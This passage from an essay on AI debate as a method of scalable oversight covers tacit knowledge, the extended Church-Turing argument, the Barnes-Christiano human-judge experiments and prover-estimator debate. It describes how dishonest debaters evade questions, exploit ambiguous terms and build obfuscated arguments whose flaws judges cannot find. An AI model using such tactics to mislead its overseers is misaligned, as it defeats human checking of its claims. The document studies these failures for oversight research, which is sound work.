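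This limit applies to debate transcripts because they consist of statements. Alice can tell the judge that damaged tissue has blurred cell borders. If the judge can't tell which borders are blurred, she can describe blurring, but the judge then has to recognise whatever she describes. The explanations can stop only when they reach something the judge can already do. For addition and simple logic, they reach that point quickly with nearly every adult.

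Ryle held that it is always possible in principle, "if not in practice", to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. People who know how to fish or cook have written manuals that help beginners. But he also wrote that experts in a discipline can only show what they know. The two claims are consistent if a person can read a true description of a skill without gaining the skill.

Most philosophers held Ryle's view for half a century. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, a person knows how to swim if they know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out how they and their allies answer Ryle's regress argument. The argument requires that people think about a truth before using it, and often they don't. Someone who turns a doorknob to leave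 a room uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, but doesn't think about it first.

An obvious objection is that a beginner can know the relevant fact and still be unable to swim. An instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully say, "That is a way in which you could swim." The beginner believes this and now knows that it is a way to swim, but would sink in the pool. Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong manner. Knowing how to swim means grasping that fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which comes with the ability to use it. Critics find this notion obscure, and one of them suspects that it presupposes the know-how it was supposed to explain. *Against intellectualism* (Noë, 2005) maintains that Stanley and Williamson gave no reason to take their thesis seriously.

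Carlotta Pavese offered a more precise version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. She compares a practical way of thinking about a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into the smallest operations the system can perform. Decomposition in a debate has the same structure, with leaf questions as the smallest operations.

The outcome of this dispute makes little difference to oversight. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right and the pathologist's skill is knowledge of a fact, the judge can read a sentence stating that fact without acquiring the skill.

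### Which tacit knowledge could become explicit

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the examples of riding a bicycle and swimming.

Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. When people recognise a face, they attend to the face and rely on its features, but are aware of the features only in passing. He calls the first kind of awareness focal and the second subsidiary. People can report what they attend to, but they are unsure, or wholly ignorant, of what they rely on. Shifting their attention to what they rely on does not help because, Polanyi writes, "when we focus our attention wholly on a particular, we destroy its meaning". For example,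 a pianist who starts watching their own fingers tends to lose the tune.

This explains why people have trouble describing their own skills, but others can still measure what they do. Polanyi's 1958 book *Personal Knowledge* gives a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. The rider steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Polanyi pointed out that cyclists do not know this rule and that learning it would not teach anybody to ride. He also made the stronger claim that science cannot do without a tacit element, however much scientists write down.

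Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thought that the word "tacit" covered too many things, so in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they keep it secret or do not realise that others lack it. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded from published papers without contact with a group that had already built one. A judge can often obtain such knowledge by asking the right question. After that, the judge lacks only data or an explanation that the expert has.

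Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and the brain. Collins's main example is also balancing on a bicycle. This kind of knowledge can be made explicit, since scientists can write down how balancing works and engineers can build machines that do it. But a human rider can't apply the written rule fast enough to stay up. Collins suggested that a rider could follow it step by step if the bicycle fell much more slowly, as it would under very weak gravity.

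Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and members learn it by taking part. Cycling through traffic requires a feel for what drivers expect and how much to read into eye contact, which vary between countries and change over time. Collins thought that no method then known could make this kind of knowledge explicit, and that a machine could acquire it only by living in a society as people do. Judges need it in ordinary legal work, such as when a contract requires delivery within a "reasonable" time and what counts as reasonable depends on what people in the trade would accept.

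### Mary and the limits of statements

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson published a thought experiment that tests whether statements can convey every fact. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour and vision from books and a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson held that she learns what seeing red is like, so her books had left out some facts despite covering all the physical ones.

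One well-known reply uses Ryle's distinction to argue that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new fact. Another is that she comes to know an old fact in a new way, much as Stanley and Williamson's swimmer does. Jackson later rejected the conclusion he had drawn from the example.

Most questions put to a judge don't depend on who is right about Mary. Before leaving her room, she could use a spectrometer to tell which tomatoes are red and to predict which ones shoppers would choose. The only questions she couldn't answer would be about what it is like to see red.

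### Experts who cannot give their reasons

"I just know" can describe three quite different situations, and they have different consequences for oversight.

Sometimes an expert has a short reason but cannot state it. Carlson, a chick sexer, had used the shape of the bump for decades, but two psychologists had to write the rule down. An AI debater that found such a rule could tell the judge, who could try it on chicks whose sex was already known. In the hatcheries, sexers settled disagreements by cutting the bird open and looking at its organs. A judge could therefore learn whether a rule or a sexer was reliable without having the skill.

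Sometimes a justification exists but is too long for anyone to go through. Computers have worked out every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them a player can force checkmate but needs 549 moves. The complete justification for the first move lists a response to every possible defence, and even a grandmaster can't extract a shorter one from it. Debate suits this situation, as long as a debater can find the error in a false justification.

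Some reliable judgements may have no justification in words, of any length. Polanyi and Collins believed that some human knowledge is like this. No exchange of arguments would then give the judge a reason to accept the claim on its merits, though the judge could still check how often the expert had been right before. It is hard to show that any actual judgement is of this kind, because failing to find a justification does not prove that there is none. For twenty years, telling male chicks from female ones seemed to Biederman to be such a case. Whether a judgement is of this kind also depends on whether a complete record of the computation in the expert's brain would count as a justification.

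### How much of a preference fits into words

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, posted in October 2026, Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's judgement can be put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields (coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour) and 317 million existing human judgements of them. Editors had accepted or rejected some of the texts, juries had given prizes to others, and readers had voted for or cited many more. From this data they built 42 prediction tasks, such as guessing which answer to a mathematics question the asker would accept.

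For each task they compared three predictors. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass. They call what it captures verifiable. The second adds criteria written in ordinary language, for instance that an argument should have no hidden assumptions, and a language model scores each text against them. The articulable part is what these criteria add. The third is a language model trained directly on the texts and outcomes, with the scores from the other two as extra input. If it predicts better than the second, it has picked up something the criteria missed, and this remainder is the candidate for tacit preference.

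They measure accuracy by the chance that a predictor ranks a preferred text above one that was not preferred, where 0.5 is pure guessing. The share of preference that words capture is then

$$\text{articulated share}=\frac{A_{\text{criteria}}-0.5}{A_{\text{full}}-0.5}$$

where *A* is the accuracy of each predictor. For votes on short stories posted to an online writing forum, the criteria reach 0.665 and the full model 0.792, which gives 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. The results for several tasks are as follows.

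| What the predictors had to guess | Share that written criteria capture |
|---|---|
| Stories that experts chose for best-of lists | All of it |
| Readers' votes on jokes | About 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Readers' votes on stories | 57% |

The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference overall in each of coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but less on some individual tasks. They missed 8% to 26% on mathematics tasks and 8% to 28% on coding tasks. Programs alone captured much less, from 13% to 80%. Automatic correctness checks hardly predicted which mathematical answers people accepted, but criteria about clear and complete argument did somewhat better.

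The remainder matters when someone has to choose. When the criteria and the full model picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For votes on stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

Spangher and colleagues tested whether they had missed some criteria. On the story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.668. Better wording and stronger scoring models did not close the gap either. The researchers also removed misleading clues, such as the time of day someone posted a story. These tests count against the idea that the remainder is just a very long list of ordinary criteria. Two people who read high-scoring texts that the criteria had underrated noticed common features, including clear writing, a twist and novelty, but adding criteria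 based on these features hardly narrowed the gap.

The remainder tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks), which is what we would expect if it consisted of Collins's collective knowledge. But Spangher and colleagues did not test that explanation directly, and they say they have not shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. Whether knowledge counts as articulable also depends on who reads the words. One of the best criteria for jokes was the single word "virality", which is useful only to a reader who can already tell which jokes will spread. The language model could tell, but a judge who could not would be unable to apply the criterion, like Ryle's chess player with his maxims.

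All the outcomes in the data are choices or votes, so the study measures agreement with a community, not whether a claim is true. The criteria came from automated searches and a collection of published rubrics and rules. No one who works in any of the seven fields wrote a rubric for the study, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar got their rule by interviewing a working expert.

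## Is every gap between judge and AI a gap in computation?

A pathologist recognises damaged tissue because her brain turns the light from a slide into a verdict, presumably by a computation. An untrained judge might then reach the same verdict by working through the same computation on paper, however long it took. If so, the two would differ only in speed, and the debate theorems would cover tacit gaps after all. Brown-Cohen and Irving make a short argument of this kind about AI systems in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

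They are answering a complaint about their own theorem, which assumes that the AI's work breaks down into steps a person can judge. Critics could object that some work does not break down in this way. The reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human judgement is a computation.
2. Whatever an AI system does to reach an answer is also a computation.
3. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, one kind of computer can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown.
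4. So a person could carry out the AI's computation in steps that people can judge, and the number of steps would grow only polynomially.

Brown-Cohen and Irving claim only that anyone who accepts the thesis must give up the strongest form of the complaint, which is that some AI computations have no human-sized steps. Even this would be a large result. *Debate update*, a post about early experiments with human judges, describes the ultimate goal of such research as a mechanism for people to learn anything a model knows.

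### The extended Church–Turing thesis

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. In the mid-1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed, in effect, that such a machine can do any calculation a person could do by following definite instructions. The original thesis is not about speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes versions extending it to physics and complexity theory as modern reimaginings.

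The extended thesis adds a limit on time. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) states that for every type of computer that could physically exist, there is a constant *c* such that a Turing machine can reproduce *t* steps of its work in at most $t^c$ steps. The main evidence is that all the ordinary designs people have come up with satisfy this limit. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) give some of the known bounds in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*. A machine with one tape can reproduce *T* steps of a machine with several tapes in at most about $T^2$ steps. A machine with several tapes can reproduce *T* steps of a computer with ordinary random-access memory in at most about $T^3$ steps.

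Nobody has proved the thesis. It applies only to "reasonable" machines, and Ladha and colleagues argue that defining that word precisely would mean solving some of the hardest open problems in complexity theory.

Quantum computers are the main reason to doubt the thesis. A large one could factor integers in polynomial time, which no known method on an ordinary computer can do, and the best known way to simulate a quantum computer on a Turing machine takes exponential time. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that quantum computers have already beaten all ordinary ones at sampling the output of random quantum circuits, a nearly useless task. When he informally polled other researchers, fewer than half thought anyone had achieved this. Some prominent computer scientists, including Leonid Levin and Gil Kalai, doubt that working quantum computers are possible.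 Because such machines may be possible, careful authors often state the thesis for quantum Turing machines instead.

The qualification hardly matters for overseeing current AI systems, because they run on ordinary chips. The 2018 debate theorem would cover even the yes-or-no questions that a quantum computer can answer in polynomial time, because they all lie in PSPACE, though an honest debater might need exponential time.

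The first premise is too weak for the argument. A thermostat also computes, but it can't run a chess program. The argument requires that a person can follow any program, and there is good reason to believe this. Turing based his machine on a human clerk, and Ladha and colleagues point out that a clerk with pen and paper can simulate the machine. Denying that human judgement is a computation therefore does little to weaken the argument, since the clerk only has to follow rules.

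### A derivation too long to produce

Brown-Cohen and Irving concede that the polynomial might be enormous. If it were $n^{100}$, a ten-step AI computation could become one of $10^{100}$ steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

They are particularly worried about shortcuts that a model learns in training. A language model might learn from a huge collection of text a rule of thumb that answers a question almost at once, while a version that people could judge would be about as long as the collection. Their theorem requires the honest debater to write out the long version, so the guarantee would be useless in practice. They suggest debating the AI's short version instead and expanding only the step in dispute. This allows obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents a later protocol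 aimed at that problem.

But it is hard to see how simulation alone could cause such a slowdown. The slowdowns that Ladha and colleagues list are quadratic and cubic. A neural network needs hardly any translation, because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions, each of which a person can check with a calculator. The number of steps might grow enormously if every step also had to make sense to the judge as a reason, such as "the borders of these cells are blurred". The extended thesis doesn't limit how many such steps an argument needs, or even imply that such an argument exists, because it is only about reproducing a machine's operations.

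"Steps a human can judge" can therefore mean either operations that a person can check or reasons that a person can follow. The thesis supports the conclusion only under the first meaning, and the overhead is then modest.

### Weights as advice

A person needs the same information as a machine even to reproduce its operations. Suppose a hospital program reports patients' blood groups by looking up each patient's number in a table. The lookup takes almost no computation and is easy for a person who has the table, but no amount of extra time would let a person do it without the table.

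Complexity theorists call such information advice. A machine receives an advice string along with its input, and the string is the same for every input of a given length. The theory limits the string's length but not how it was obtained, so advice can answer questions that no amount of computing can. Suppose, for example, that we number all computer programs. Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every *n*, whether program *n* ever stops running. But if we write the question about program *n* as a row of *n* ones, there is only one question of each length, so one bit of advice answers it.

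Ladha and colleagues count neural networks among the models of computation that, like machines with advice, may use a different device for each input length. The comparison with advice is also useful for a single trained network. Training uses a large number of examples to set the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results, and the weights then stay the same from one question to the next. Unlike the advice about which programs stop, the weights can be recomputed by a program, but the program needs the training examples and not just the question.

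Data can add power even in the technical sense. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) explains that an ordinary learning algorithm trained on the results of quantum experiments can solve problems that are out of reach for ordinary algorithms without such data. This does not contradict the quantum form of the extended thesis, because a quantum system did the hard part of the computation when it produced the results.

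A developer can give the judge the weights, or at least a way to look up any one of them. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how few bits a judge has to read already makes a similar assumption, that everyone knows the circuit in dispute. The missing weights therefore don't prevent a debate about what a particular network computes, but a patient's question is about a tumour rather than the network.

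### Thirty halvings and one multiplication

In a made-up example, a neural network takes in a scan, performs about a billion operations and outputs "malignant". Alice reports this output, and Bob denies that the network produced it.

They can settle the dispute by repeatedly halving the computation, as they did with the prime count. Since $2^{30}$ is slightly more than a billion, thirty halvings leave a single operation. If that operation is 0.62 × 0.50 and Alice has given 0.31, the judge confirms her answer with a calculator and awards her the debate. If the network had output "benign", Bob could have steered the debate to an operation that Alice had got wrong.

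The judge now knows that the network's output is "malignant", but has learned nothing from the check about whether the patient has cancer. A judge who had never heard the word "malignant" and did not know that the numbers came from a scan could have done the same check. If an engineer had accidentally swapped the two labels in the training data, the network would output "benign" for this tumour, and an honest Alice would defend that output just as successfully.

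The network here plays the same role as the written plan in the caffeine review. The debate establishes what the network outputs, but the patient wanted to know whether that output is true. The same gap exists in principle for the prime count, but a short proof closes it by showing that a program which tests every number and adds up the successes will return the number of primes. Nobody has such a proof that a network trained on scans will recognise cancer.

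The output would be good evidence if the judge also knew that biopsies had confirmed 90 of the network's last 100 "malignant" results. But it would be good evidence because of the biopsies, and a printout from the network would work as well as a debate if nobody doubted the printout.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study almost the reverse situation. Their user can't see inside a language model, and the model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the user tests the claim directly. If the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the user picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against the records for speakers and rooms. A schedule with a conflict fails this test with probability at least 1/*J*. Their guarantee requires a bound of this kind on how often a false claim passes a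 check. No useful bound exists for the multiplication in the scan case, because the network's diagnosis passes every arithmetic check even when it is wrong about a tumour.

The same reasoning applies to the pathologist. A complete record of her brain activity would show how she arrived at "damaged", and a patient enough judge could confirm that each event followed from the ones before. The judge could confirm the same thing from a record of a bad pathologist's brain activity.

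### Putting the training data into the question

Defenders of the simulation argument can best reply by enlarging the question. The network's weights came from training on data, so the debaters can argue about every step from the data to the prediction. Alice now claims that a stated learning method, applied to a stated collection of scans with biopsy results, produces a network that classifies this scan as malignant. Bob can contest any step of the training or any of the data. If he denies that the biopsy for scan 481,112 found cancer, the leaf question is for the first time about a tumour, and the judge answers it by looking up the pathology report.

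Suppose the collection has a million scans, training goes through it 100 times, and learning from a scan takes three times as many operations as classifying one. The full computation then takes about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

| | Prediction only | Training and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $10^9$ | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Halvings | 30 | 59 |
| What the judge can look up | One piece of arithmetic | One piece of arithmetic or one biopsy report |
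| What the judge still takes on trust | That the network is right | That the biopsies are right and the learning method works on new scans |

There are fewer than twice as many halvings, but the debaters must account for 300 million times as many operations. This is feasible for a small medical network, because a modern chip could repeat the training within hours, but training the largest language models occupies a data centre for months. Developers could do this work only once by debating the training run, agreeing on the resulting weights, and then debating only individual predictions. They would also have to keep all the data and make the run exactly repeatable. This takes some care, because chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can then change the result.

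Even with perfect records, the judge has to assume that the learning method turns true examples into true predictions about new cases. Suppose a second method, which copies the diagnosis of the most similar scans in the collection, labels the same scan benign. "The first method gives malignant" and "the second method gives benign" are both true, and an honest debater can defend either. The judge can't use the examples to choose between the methods, because both diagnoses of the new scan are consistent with everything in the collection.

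Developers can make this assumption much weaker by holding back some of the biopsied scans from training. If the network gets 94% of 10,000 randomly chosen held-back scans right, its accuracy on scans from the same source is very likely within about half a percentage point of 94%. That it got 9,400 right is a claim about a count, which debate handles well. The judge then only has to assume that the new patient resembles the patients in the test, as doctors do with any diagnostic test.

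This works because biopsies eventually provide the answers. Overseers most want help with questions for which nobody has a set of known answers, such as the effects of a policy that no country has tried. The assumptions about learning can't be checked this way for those questions. A proposal called learning the prior would have AI systems write out such assumptions for people to judge.

### Where an AI's advantage comes from

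Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, use the extended thesis to argue that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world. They use the quantum version, which implies that a quantum Turing machine could efficiently simulate any AI system. An AI is therefore unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as every problem in NP), let alone of PSPACE-hard problems. A system that appears to solve them has probably learned something about the cases that occur in practice.

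Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Simplified versions of this problem are NP-hard, but AlphaFold needs to succeed only on proteins like those found in nature, and it learned about these from shapes that laboratories had already measured. Lechner and colleagues conclude that research on oversight should focus on learning, and they build a mathematical model of it. They criticise earlier work on debate for mostly analysing the game for a known judge and ignoring that debate is meant to train a model.

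This is a fair criticism of the 2018 theorem, which relies on perfect play across PSPACE. It applies less to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, where the honest debater does only slightly more work than the task requires.

The two uses of the thesis are compatible. Both imply that, leaving quantum computers aside, computing power alone gives an AI at most a polynomial advantage over a person with pen and paper. Brown-Cohen and Irving infer that a person could in principle follow the AI's computation. This is true if the person has the weights, but, as in the scan case, following the computation may reveal little about the world. Lechner and colleagues infer that something other than computation must explain an AI's success on problems that look intractable. Their inference also requires assuming that quantum computers can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently, which most specialists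 believe but nobody has proved. Given that assumption, they can conclude that such success depends on special features of the cases, which the AI may have learned from data.

AlphaFold is a less clear example of this than it seems. Many proteins fold within seconds in a test tube. If the quantum version of the thesis is true, a quantum computer could simulate this folding from the laws of physics with at most a polynomial slowdown. So computation could, in principle, have supplied much of what AlphaFold learned from measurements. Computation could not have supplied the table of blood groups, because no calculation from general laws would reveal a particular patient's blood group.

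The thesis also doesn't show that learned facts are the larger part of an AI's advantage, because it ignores polynomial differences, which can be huge. A person who needs ten seconds per multiplication would take 317 years to do the billion that a processor can do in one second. An AI can also surpass people without having observed anything about the world that they haven't. AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, which any novice can learn, and became stronger than human players by playing against itself.

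## Intuitions learned from data and arguments too long to check

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who tested debate on human judges, worked from the hypothesis that people and models know things in broadly two ways. They can reason step by step, as in logic or arithmetic, or they can learn from data and generalise to new cases. A bookkeeper knows a company's total spending because she added up the receipts. A farmer who looks at the sky and expects rain by evening may be generalising from many similar skies.

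Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano explain why they had hoped debate would also cover much of what models learn from data. A model might reach an answer by a shortcut and still be able to defend it with an argument in which a person could follow every step. The argument might be enormous, but a debate checks only a small part of it. Their experiments made them much less hopeful.

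### Physics puzzles before a lay judge

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is to say what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

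At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or went back to their most persuasive point. The researchers then made each debater state a few short claims and devoted each round to a single disputed claim. In later versions, a debater who wanted to choose the next dispute had to give up a small part of their score, which they could recover only by exposing a real error.

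Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguity. Barnes gave Filan an example in a 2021 interview for a podcast on AI safety. In a puzzle about icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus its air bubble in another. Cross-examination deals with this, because a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued has to say which meaning it intended. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

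A puzzle about the surprising behaviour of a slinky, a loosely coiled toy spring, caused a different problem. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid such questions because they did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason for an answer is that people have seen it happen. They wanted puzzles that people could answer by understanding them, so the experiments tested debate on the type of knowledge that suits it best.

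Barnes and Christiano concluded that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that earns this confidence and that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they often trust these concepts because the concepts have worked before. In a debate, they must either justify the concepts to the judge or argue without them. The debaters wrote out less than half of one honest argument, and it already had around 30 claims. At the lowest level of that argument, the largest disagreement was only between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%, but the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

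Knowledge that comes purely from data is even harder to defend. Barnes asked Filan to imagine a model that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. Suppose the rule was right in 900,000 of a million training cases, and Alice claims 950,000. In principle, she and Bob can settle this like the prime count, by halving the data until they reach one case that the judge can look up. But Bob has to know which half Alice has overstated, and neither debater remembers how the rule did on each case, because they kept only the rule from training. They could go through all the data again, as in the debate over scans and biopsies, but Barnes thinks it unreasonable to do this every time such a question comes up.

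### A flaw that neither debater can find

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has factors but not what they are.

Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into a million ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of her million claims is false, but to identify it he would have to know roughly where the factor is. If he could keep doing that for smaller and smaller ranges, he could factor the number. If he picks a range at random, Alice's claim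 about it will be true 999,999 times out of a million.

The example assumes that neither debater can factor the number. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but as of December 2026 the assumption still stands for ordinary computers, because even the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not provide a polynomial-time method for factoring. If someone found one, this example would fail, but the same problem would arise wherever it is easier to know that an argument has a flaw than to find the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the everyday example of a program whose author has put all the code for a task into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

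A judge who refused to believe any argument whose flaws would be hard to find would also reject honest arguments. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with a million steps, and Bob dishonestly says it contains an error that he can't locate. If the judge checks a random step, it will be correct. But a random step in the dishonest argument about RSA-2048 is almost always correct too, so the judge would have to check a large share of the steps to tell the two arguments apart.

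Barnes and Christiano do not think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof about primality tests would be much easier to find than a factor, so if nobody has found a mistake, there probably isn't one. They worried more about their physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, someone could write an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had studied, and they saw no feature that would reliably identify such arguments. An experienced physicist might sense that an argument's approach is needlessly messy, but that sense is a learned intuition, and the physicist would have to justify it to the judge. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown any of this by experiment, but had written a number of these arguments and judged by eye that the method seemed general.

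If they are right, debate can verify much less than the early theorems suggested. Barnes and Christiano had added cross-examination, which extended the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate update* concludes that once the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, which resembles NP except that the checker may make random choices. In practice, this restricts debate to arguments short enough for the honest debater to write out in full.

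### A million steps that each expand into a million

Doubly-efficient debate has this restriction, so it fails if Alice's argument is too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore models a debate that starts from the AI's own shorter argument.

The model adds a second oracle, which represents what the AI has learned, and lets both oracles answer "I don't know". Whenever the human oracle answers yes or no, the AI's oracle gives the same answer. It also answers some questions to which the human oracle responds "I don't know". A program can replace any answer from the AI's oracle with steps that a person can judge, and a function in the model sets the number of steps for each question length.

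Suppose the AI's argument has a million steps, and each expands into a million steps that a person can judge. The full version then has $10^{12}$ steps. If each step costs a thousandth of a cent to produce, the full version costs $10 million.

Recursion seems to make this affordable. Alice writes out only her own million steps, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. She expands that step into a million smaller ones, Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks it by asking a person at most one question. Alice writes about two million steps in total, which costs $20. The saving grows with more levels, because the debaters expand only one step at each level.

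The protocol fails when Alice's steps include questions that even the AI's oracle cannot answer. She can answer "no" to all of them, as she did for the million ranges that might contain a factor of RSA-2048. One of those answers is wrong, but Bob also gets "I don't know" for every range, so he can't tell which step to expand. If he picks one at random, he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. To be sure of finding it, the debaters have to expand every step, which brings the total back to $10^{12}$.

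The same post explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about the factors of the product. If the copy claims to know that a range contains no factor when the range does contain one, Bob can prove the copy wrong. This works only if Alice can't distinguish his planted question from the real ones. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, Bob can't make a suitable question. A reader pointed out that the copy could also answer "I don't know". The researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the judge had reason to believe the two questions were equally hard, and that they knew of no useful way to formalise such a belief.

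### Prover-estimator debate

A year later, Brown-Cohen and Irving announced a protocol in which Alice, the prover, answers the question and supports her answer with subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and he never has to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
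3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.
5. When they reach a leaf question, the judge answers it.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. Alice starts with a small expected reward equal to a fixed stake multiplied by the probability Bob gives to her answer. In each round, the protocol calculates the probability of the current claim from Bob's probabilities for its subclaims, and compares the result with the probability he gave the claim before. Alice gains an amount proportional to the difference if it is in the direction she predicted, and loses that amount if it is in the other direction. After the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's probabilities in this comparison. The stakes grow each round, so Alice can make up for all her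 earlier losses by catching Bob in a late inconsistency.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer, "yes", and supports it with 100 subclaims, all of which must be true for the answer to be correct. Only one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the recursive protocol, Bob has to point to one subclaim, so he would lose 99 times out of 100.

In the new protocol, Bob gives "yes" a probability of zero. He adds that exactly one of the subclaims is false and that it could equally well be any of them, which makes each one 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She then has to send one subclaim to the judge. If she picks at random and says that Bob's 99% was too low, her expected gain is

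$$0.99\times(1-0.99)+0.01\times(0-0.99)=0$$

She usually gains 0.01 points, but once in a hundred debates she loses 0.99, so her expected gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 99% was too high. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

### When honest arguments win

An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly if asked, down to the leaves, which must be questions that the judge can answer. She doesn't have to explain how she knows, so she may answer an intermediate subclaim from a learned intuition, as long as she can also answer the subclaims it splits into.

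Her argument must also be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of reaching the wrong verdict on the main claim is at most ρε. With 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100, because Bob can move the main claim from certainly true to certainly false by lowering his probability for each subclaim by one percentage point. An argument from many studies can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works and the question is whether most do, Bob has to lower his probability for every favourable study by about 25 percentage points to reverse the verdict, so ρ is 4.

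Suppose Alice splits the question *d* times, each time into *q* subclaims. The completeness theorem states that if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy that guarantees

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

no matter what Bob does, even if he has unlimited computing power. The soundness theorem states that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that ensures

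$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's payoff}]\;\le\;\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where the average is over many questions and η is a margin that Bob can make smaller by working harder. Soundness requires neither a stable argument nor an Alice who can answer her own subclaims.

A single split into 100 subclaims shows what goes wrong without stability. The developer must choose ρ in advance because it sets the stakes. The table gives a truthful Alice's payoff when Bob is honest and when he lies as well as he can, by giving her true answer zero probability.

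| Alice's true argument | Stakes set for | Payoff if Bob is honest | Payoff if Bob lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the studies agree | ρ = 4 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| All 100 steps must hold | ρ = 4 | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
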